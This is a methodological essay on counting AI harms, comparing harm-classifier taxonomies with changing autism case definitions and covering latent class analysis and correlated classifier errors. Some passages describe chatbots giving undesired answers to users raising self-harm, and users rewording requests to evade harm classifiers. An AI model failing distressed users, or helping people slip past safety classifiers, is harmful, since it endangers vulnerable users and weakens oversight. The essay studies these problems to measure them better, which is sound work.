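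Neither entry counts the event in the question, so even 10,014 is not a true lower bound. Without the two entries, the 2025 total would apparently be between 14 and 25, including the safety tests, which involved no user in distress. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories, a second catalogue, run by the OECD, gave one harm for 2024 and four harms, from three cases, for 2025. They acknowledge that the lower bounds are unrepresentative but note that these bounds point in the same direction as their main estimate.

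### From weekly users to harmful conversations

The main estimate is 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

1. Estimate the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American. This rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
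2. Apply OpenAI's 0.15% to every week, which gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. Multiply by the share of undesired answers, taken from OpenAI's tests: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The second step converts a count of users into a count of conversations. Somebody who has three such conversations in a week is counted once, so the true number of conversations could easily be several times higher, as Mengesha and colleagues partly recognise. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas their question includes any request for support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The third step probably makes the estimate too high. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. An answer can also fall short of OpenAI's standard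 without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the trend is more reliable than the totals because a constant bias cancels out. If every affected user had three conversations a week in both years, both totals would triple but their ratio would not change. They estimate that exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per relevant conversation fell by almost half. They classify this as "mitigating", with a probability of 59% after allowing for rough uncertainty in the inputs. The probability is 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating", in which both exposure and harm per conversation rise.

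The fall depends entirely on the third step, which relies on one company's tests of its own models. The drop from 20% to 8% has support from real use. OpenAI estimates that undesired answers in actual conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after the October update, close to the 60% fall in the tests. The larger drop in August, from 60% to 20%, has no such support. The method also assumes that the 0.15% figure held on every chatbot throughout both years, so it cannot detect a change in how often people raise the subject.

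The same framework has firmer data for self-driving cars. US companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, and miles driven are a natural unit of exposure. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles.

A chatbot developer could answer the self-harm question by randomly sampling conversations from its own records, with a higher chance of selection for those a classifier scores as risky, as Pinterest does with views. People would then judge whether the user sought support and whether the chatbot discouraged self-harm. The higher chance of selection is essential because, if 0.03% of conversations are relevant, a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain about three relevant ones.

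## Autism, and where the comparison with epidemiology breaks down

The measles virus exists however a case is defined, but nothing comparable underlies a definition of harm. When a company decides that its chatbot must not explain how to pick a lock, it is partly stating a norm about what people should be able to ask. A critic could therefore say that bridging studies and crosswalks rest on a false analogy. Epidemiologists adjust imperfect counts of something real, whereas two companies with different harm taxonomies may want to forbid different things.

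Autism is a useful test of this objection because it has no biological marker, so doctors diagnose it from behaviour. The American Psychiatric Association decides which behaviours count, and how many a person must show, in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The fifth edition (DSM-5) replaced the fourth (DSM-IV) in 2013, and US health authorities then applied both sets of criteria to the same children's records.

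### The same children under DSM-IV and DSM-5

Since 2000, a CDC network has counted autistic eight-year-olds in selected areas every two years. For most of that time, staff copied descriptions of behaviour from medical and school records, and trained clinicians decided whether each child met the network's definition. The network could count a child who had no diagnosis. *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* (Baio, Wiggins and colleagues, 2018) sets out the two versions of the definition that the clinicians used for 2014.

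| | DSM-IV version | DSM-5 version |
|---|---|---|
| First way to qualify | At least six behaviours (two social, one in communication, one restricted or repetitive) and a developmental concern by age three | All three social behaviours and at least two of four restricted or repetitive ones |
| Second way to qualify | At least two behaviours, one of them social, and a sign typical of autism, such as little interest in others | Any earlier autism diagnosis in the records |

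Of the 4,920 children who met at least one version, 4,236 met both, 422 met only the DSM-IV version and 262 met only the DSM-5 version. DSM-5 therefore gave 3% fewer cases, and kappa for agreement between the two was 0.85. The network reported a prevalence of 16.8 per 1,000 children for 2014 under DSM-IV. Applying the same ratio would lower that to about 16.2. Prevalence had been 6.7 per 1,000 in 2000, so the switch to DSM-5 cannot explain the long rise.

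The two counts are close largely because DSM-5 lets anyone with an established DSM-IV diagnosis keep it. Of the 4,498 children counted under DSM-5, 681 qualified only because of an earlier diagnosis. The table shows the effect of removing that rule and gives results for two other groups.

| Group | DSM-IV cases | DSM-5 cases | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-olds, 2014 | 4,658 | 4,498 | 0.97 |
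| The same, without the diagnosis clause | 4,658 | 3,817 | 0.82 |
| Four-year-olds, 2014 | 1,208 | 1,003 | 0.83 |
| Eight-year-olds in Atlanta, 2012 | 771 | 800 | 1.04 |
| The same, without the diagnosis clause | 771 | 690 | 0.89 |

The figures for younger children come from *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years*. The switch probably affected these figures more because many four-year-olds did not have a diagnosis yet. Among eight-year-olds with a diagnosis, the median age when they first received one was four years and four months.

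The Atlanta figures come from Wiggins, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of autism spectrum disorder surveillance status*. They report that kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.63 without the children who qualified only through a diagnosis. Their published counts imply a smaller fall, to about 0.72, if those children are treated as non-cases. Either way, the definitions agree partly because one refers to the other. A new harm taxonomy that kept everything the old classifier had flagged would also seem close to the old taxonomy.

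Some children may have changed status because reviewers were inconsistent rather than because the criteria differed. When two clinicians independently reviewed the same records under DSM-IV, their kappa was 0.77, which is lower than the kappa between the two definitions.

The network changed its definition again in 2018. It now counts any child whose records contain an autism diagnosis, a school classification of autism or a billing code for it. Maenner, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of 2 Case Definitions*, applied the new definition to the records for 2014 and 2016 and found 8,783 cases, 4% fewer than the 9,153 found under the previous definition. That ratio would be wrong for earlier years. The new definition covers 85% of the children whom the network had counted for 2016 but only 64% of those it had counted for 2000, when doctors and schools recognised autism less often.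 An analyst who reduced the 2000 figure by 4% would get 6.4 per 1,000, but the figure under the new definition could be as low as 4.3, depending on how many children the new definition would add.

### Counting without a biological marker

Researchers could make these comparisons without a test to show who is really autistic. They needed records detailed enough to apply both definitions, and people who could apply each one fairly consistently. A comparison of two harm taxonomies can meet the same requirements, so the lack of an independent fact about what counts as harm does not rule out a bridging study.

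Without a marker, however, nobody can tell from the data which count is correct or which definition should be the reference. Maenner and colleagues give the new definition a sensitivity of 86% and a precision of 89%, using the previous definition as the reference. Using the new definition as the reference swaps these figures, giving the previous definition a sensitivity of 89% and a precision of 86%.

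The objection still has some force. Evidence can show that a definition of autism works badly. Clinicians agreed poorly on one of the DSM-IV subtypes, for example, which supported the decision to merge the subtypes. Poor agreement among labellers can likewise show that a harm rule is badly worded, but good agreement cannot show that the rule forbids the right things.

In *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) accept that every harm taxonomy contains value judgements about "what counts as harm and whose harm matters". They try to make their own less arbitrary by comparing its 11 broad categories with 11 ethical theories, and report strong agreement on nine categories and moderate agreement on two. But that agreement is very general. Although most ethical theories treat psychological harm as wrong, a labeller still has to decide whether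 a particular cruel joke is harmful.

Some differences between harm labels are therefore legitimate. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that the same remark can be protected by law, removed under a platform's policy, labeled toxic in one dataset and not labeled toxic in another. A bridging study can measure how often such differences occur, but it should not treat them as errors.

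### Latent class analysis

Epidemiologists can estimate a test's errors even when no reference test exists. Latent class analysis compares the results of several imperfect tests on the same people and treats each person's true status as hidden, or latent. The idea is that if two fairly good tests are positive and a third is negative, the third is probably wrong. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*.

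The simplest model assumes two hidden groups, people with the condition and people without it. It also assumes that the tests make unrelated errors within each group, which statisticians call conditional independence. With three tests, the probability that the first two are positive and the third is negative is

P(+, +, −) = π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃,

where π is prevalence, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Similar equations hold for the other seven patterns of results. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven separate numbers. The unknowns are one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities, also seven, and software can solve for them if the tests are better than chance. Two tests would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

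Conditional independence often fails in medicine. A severe infection is easier for every test to detect, and tests that look for the same antibodies tend to be wrong about the same people. Keddie and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 500 patients, each with one laboratory culture and four antibody tests. When the antibody tests shared errors, a model that assumed they did not gave biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Keddie and colleagues recommend a model that allows for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any, because it loses little precision. The analyst still has to choose which tests might share errors, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing that choice on knowledge of how the tests work.

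### Classifiers with the same blind spots

Harm classifiers are likely to share errors, because developers train them on overlapping public text and often on each other's labels. In the next table, several classifiers judge 10,000 invented conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. Within each row, the classifiers' verdicts are independent.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Harmful | Share that each classifier flags |
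|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 600 | Yes | 90% |
| Harmful but disguised | 400 | Yes | 3% |
| Harmless but alarming | 100 | No | 90% |
| Ordinary | 8,900 | No | 3% |

Latent class analysis would separate the 700 conversations that classifiers usually flag from the 9,300 that they usually pass.

| | Latent class estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 7% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 55% |
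| Specificity | 97% | 96% |

The analysis finds a hidden group of items that these classifiers tend to flag as harmful, whether or not they are. The model fits the data perfectly, so the analyst could not detect this problem from the flags. Adding more classifiers with the same blind spots would not help.

Latent class analysis also assumes that all the tests measure the same thing, which isn't true of classifiers with different taxonomies. If only one classifier's taxonomy covers defamation, the model will tend to count that classifier's correct defamation flags as false alarms. The method therefore cannot separate differences in definition from errors, which is what someone comparing harm classifiers most needs to do.

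Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far language models share mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

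k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, a form of latent class analysis for several raters. Neither this method nor an accuracy-weighted vote recovered more than 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors.

These were not harm judgements, and a "wrong" answer on an ambiguous item may just be a minority view. But human disagreement about the items explained at most about a third of the lost accuracy. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as GuardZoo, which accepted a label whenever three models agreed.

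Asking one language model the same question several times does not solve the problem. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that repeated answers are correlated and that this correlation biases the usual latent class model. After they added a term for the correlation, the latent class model's 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on balanced data. But a mistake that the language model repeats in every run can still look like a correct answer.

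*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that when errors can be related in any way, the analyst can estimate only a range. For example, if a panel flags 12% of conversations and at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong, the true share is between 7% and 17%. Narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the panel, most obviously a random sample labelled by people. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that error rates measured on one AI agent's records may not hold for another's, so the sample should come from the material being studied. People's labels then serve the same purpose as the culture in the simulation, which is a test that works differently from the others. But the labels are not fully independent of the classifiers, which learn from human labels and may have picked up people's mistakes.

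### Test sets without a population

The autism network's figures describe the children in certain counties, but most benchmarks for harm classifiers do not describe any population, because their developers write or select the prompts. If 40% of a benchmark's prompts are harmful, that figure reflects the developers' choices and does not measure how often people make harmful requests.

Weighting can correct for uneven selection, so uneven selection is not in itself the problem. In Atlanta, Wiggins and colleagues reviewed 536 of 1,542 records under DSM-5. They took all records whose outcome seemed uncertain and roughly a tenth of those in several more predictable groups. Under DSM-IV, 69% of the selected records were cases, compared with 50% of all records. The researchers weighted the records to correct for this difference, as one would in a bridging study that samples flagged and unflagged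 prompts at different rates.

A benchmark developer who draws difficult prompts from a service's logs can do the same by recording the sampling rates. Invented prompts cannot be weighted this way. They can still show which rules a classifier follows, and a comparability ratio calculated from them is correct for that set of prompts, but neither gives a rate for actual use.

The autism figures share this limitation to a lesser degree. The 2014 sites covered 8% of the country's eight-year-olds, and Baio and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure to the whole United States.

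### People who respond to the definition

People who want a forbidden answer can reword a request until a classifier passes it. Berezin and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers remain vulnerable to rewording that preserves the meaning. Health departments have no close equivalent of this problem when they count measles cases.

Doctors and schools do respond to definitions, however. *Potential impact of DSM-5 criteria on autism spectrum disorder* (2014) used older records to estimate that the new criteria would have lowered the 2008 prevalence from 11.3 to 10.0 per 1,000 children. The paper adds that the effect could be smaller in future if doctors adapted their diagnoses and notes to the new criteria. A diagnosis can also give a child access to health benefits and special education, so changes in eligibility for these can affect how many children are diagnosed.

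Families seeking an autism diagnosis and people evading a classifier can both distort a trend, but in different directions and at different speeds. A family seeking support usually wants the child to meet the definition, and diagnostic habits change over years. Someone evading a classifier wants to avoid being flagged, looks for the classifier's mistakes, and may share a successful wording with thousands of others within a day.

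Evasion can make harm seem to decline. Suppose 1% of conversations are harmful throughout, and a classifier has a specificity of 99.9%. If new wordings lower its sensitivity from 90% to 60%, the share of conversations it flags falls from 1.0% to 0.7%. An operator who corrects the 0.7% using the old sensitivity will estimate that 0.67% of conversations are harmful, and will report a fall of a third although the true rate has not changed. The operator therefore has to keep measuring sensitivity on new samples that include conversations the classifier passed, because successful evasions will be among them.

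### The definition a classifier has learned

A trained classifier can depart from the definition its developers wrote, as *DEFVERIFY* found for hate speech. Berezin and colleagues argue that a model may learn which words, topics and identities annotators tended to associate with toxicity. Comparing two classifiers' verdicts therefore means comparing the rules they have learned, which may differ from their written definitions.

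Diagnosis in everyday practice similarly departs from the manual. Among children who met the network's 2014 definition, the share who already had an autism diagnosis or school classification ranged from 58% in Colorado to 92% in Missouri. Doctors and schools in the two places evidently differed in which children they recognised as autistic, although access to specialists and other factors may also have contributed.

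The network's old method reduced the effect of these local habits because its own clinicians read the descriptions of behaviour. The 2018 method counts diagnoses made by other people, so the habits affect its results. Maenner and colleagues see this as useful because a low count may reveal a community that needs to get better at recognising autism. A count of a classifier's flags also depends partly on the classifier, but a low count is less useful there because it could mean either little harm or poor detection.

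Human reviewers are easier to correct than a trained model. The network has two clinicians independently score a random 10% of records, and its standard is 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. The DSM-IV reviews for 2014 fell just short of the agreement standard, at 89.1%. Supervisors can ask reviewers why they disagreed and retrain them, but a classifier's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. However, a developer can test a classifier by changing one word in each of a thousand prompts and seeing which verdicts change, which would be too much work for a human reviewer.

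### Reasons to keep definitions apart

Companies may not want a common definition of harm. Laws differ between countries, and so do ideas about what is offensive. A company also has little commercial reason to adopt a definition that makes its product look worse, and publishing detailed rules can help people evade them.

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) collects 493 definitions of hate speech from more than 100 cultures. Syria's legislation focuses narrowly on race, while Jordan's emphasises physical action and terrorism. A dataset of Levantine Arabic, which people speak in both countries, uses an academic definition that also covers gender and sexual orientation, so its labels do not show what either country's law forbids.

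The same collection suggests that cultural differences do not always prevent a shared definition. Of the 493 definitions, 278 come from the policies of nine technology companies, and each company's policy is one text in many translations. Each company therefore already applies one written definition across many cultures. Their reasons for not sharing a definition with each other are more likely to be commercial, or to reflect different views of what a platform is for.

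Health bodies also have authority that AI bodies lack. The Children's Health Act authorised CDC to monitor autism, and each site in the network acts as a public health authority under federal privacy law. MLCommons, which publishes the most widely shared list of AI hazards, has no comparable right to see users' conversations with a company's AI.

But legal authority does not guarantee complete or uniform data. No school system in Missouri gave the network access to its records, and the Wisconsin schools that did covered only 26% of the population. Baio and colleagues estimate that including all the missing records would have raised measured prevalence by nearly 20% in Arkansas and Tennessee. In one international comparison, most countries used COVID-19 definitions that differed from WHO's.

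A standard can also spread without legal force. The American Psychiatric Association is a professional body and cannot order CDC to use its manual, but the network based its definitions on the manual anyway. An AI hazard list could spread the same way if regulators, insurers or large customers began asking for figures that use it. Outsiders would still lack the access they need to check those figures.

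### Judging old material again

AI has a clear advantage over epidemiology when a definition changes, because an operator who has kept the conversations can have a policy-conditioned classifier judge the whole archive again. The autism network found this much harder. Delays in developing its computer systems forced it to leave out 19% of its area when it first applied DSM-5, and reports under the old method took at least four years to appear. Since 2018, staff have no longer copied descriptions of behaviour from the records, so if a future manual changes the criteria, nobody will be able to apply the new ones to the network's recent data.

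The advantage depends on what the archive contains. Berezin and colleagues define toxicity as an event in which an audience sees a message as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. Under this definition, an abusive message in Chinese would not be toxic for a recipient who cannot read Chinese. An archive that holds only the text of messages does not record who read them or how they reacted, so a researcher could not apply this definition to the archive later.

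That definition suits insults better than harmful instructions. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous even if it upsets no reader, and the text alone may be enough to judge it. For insults and harassment, an operator who expects to judge archived messages again should keep some context where privacy rules allow, such as the earlier messages and whether the recipient complained.

### Disagreements of fact and of value

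Whether a crosswalk can help depends on what the two sides disagree about. Suppose two labellers share a rule against answers that would help someone make a toxic gas. One calls a set of instructions harmful, and the other calls it harmless because a missing step makes it useless. They disagree about what the text enables, which is a factual question that a chemist can settle.

Korre and colleagues give an example of a disagreement about values. Only one of two definitions of hate speech covers sexual orientation and political opinion. A post that attacks collectivists with a homophobic slur is hate speech under that definition but not under the other. Supporters of the two definitions can agree on everything about the post and still disagree about which groups the rule should protect, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

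A crosswalk can convert figures between two definitions of harm, even when the definitions reflect different values. The two sides will still disagree about what to forbid, but they will know how much their disagreement affects the count.

A crosswalk cannot resolve a disagreement of fact, because at least one side is mistaken and the conversion would preserve the mistake. Suppose two companies apply the same rule to the same 1,000 answers about chemicals. The first labels 200 as dangerous and the second labels 120, while chemists find that 150 are. Multiplying the first company's count by 0.6 gives the second's, but both counts are wrong. The companies should instead have chemists check a random sample of answers and use the results to correct their totals.

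Many real disputes combine questions of fact and value. For example, people may disagree about how much an answer would help somebody make a weapon, which is a factual question but often a hard one, and about how much help is too much, which is a value judgment. Labellers can keep these apart by recording only the amount of help and letting each company set its own limit.

The autism network's old method had the same structure. Clinicians recorded which behaviours the files described, and a fixed rule set how many were needed to count a child as a case. Two clinicians who disagreed about whether a file described poor eye contact could reread the file. The required number of behaviours was a convention, and the network could change it and recount the same children.
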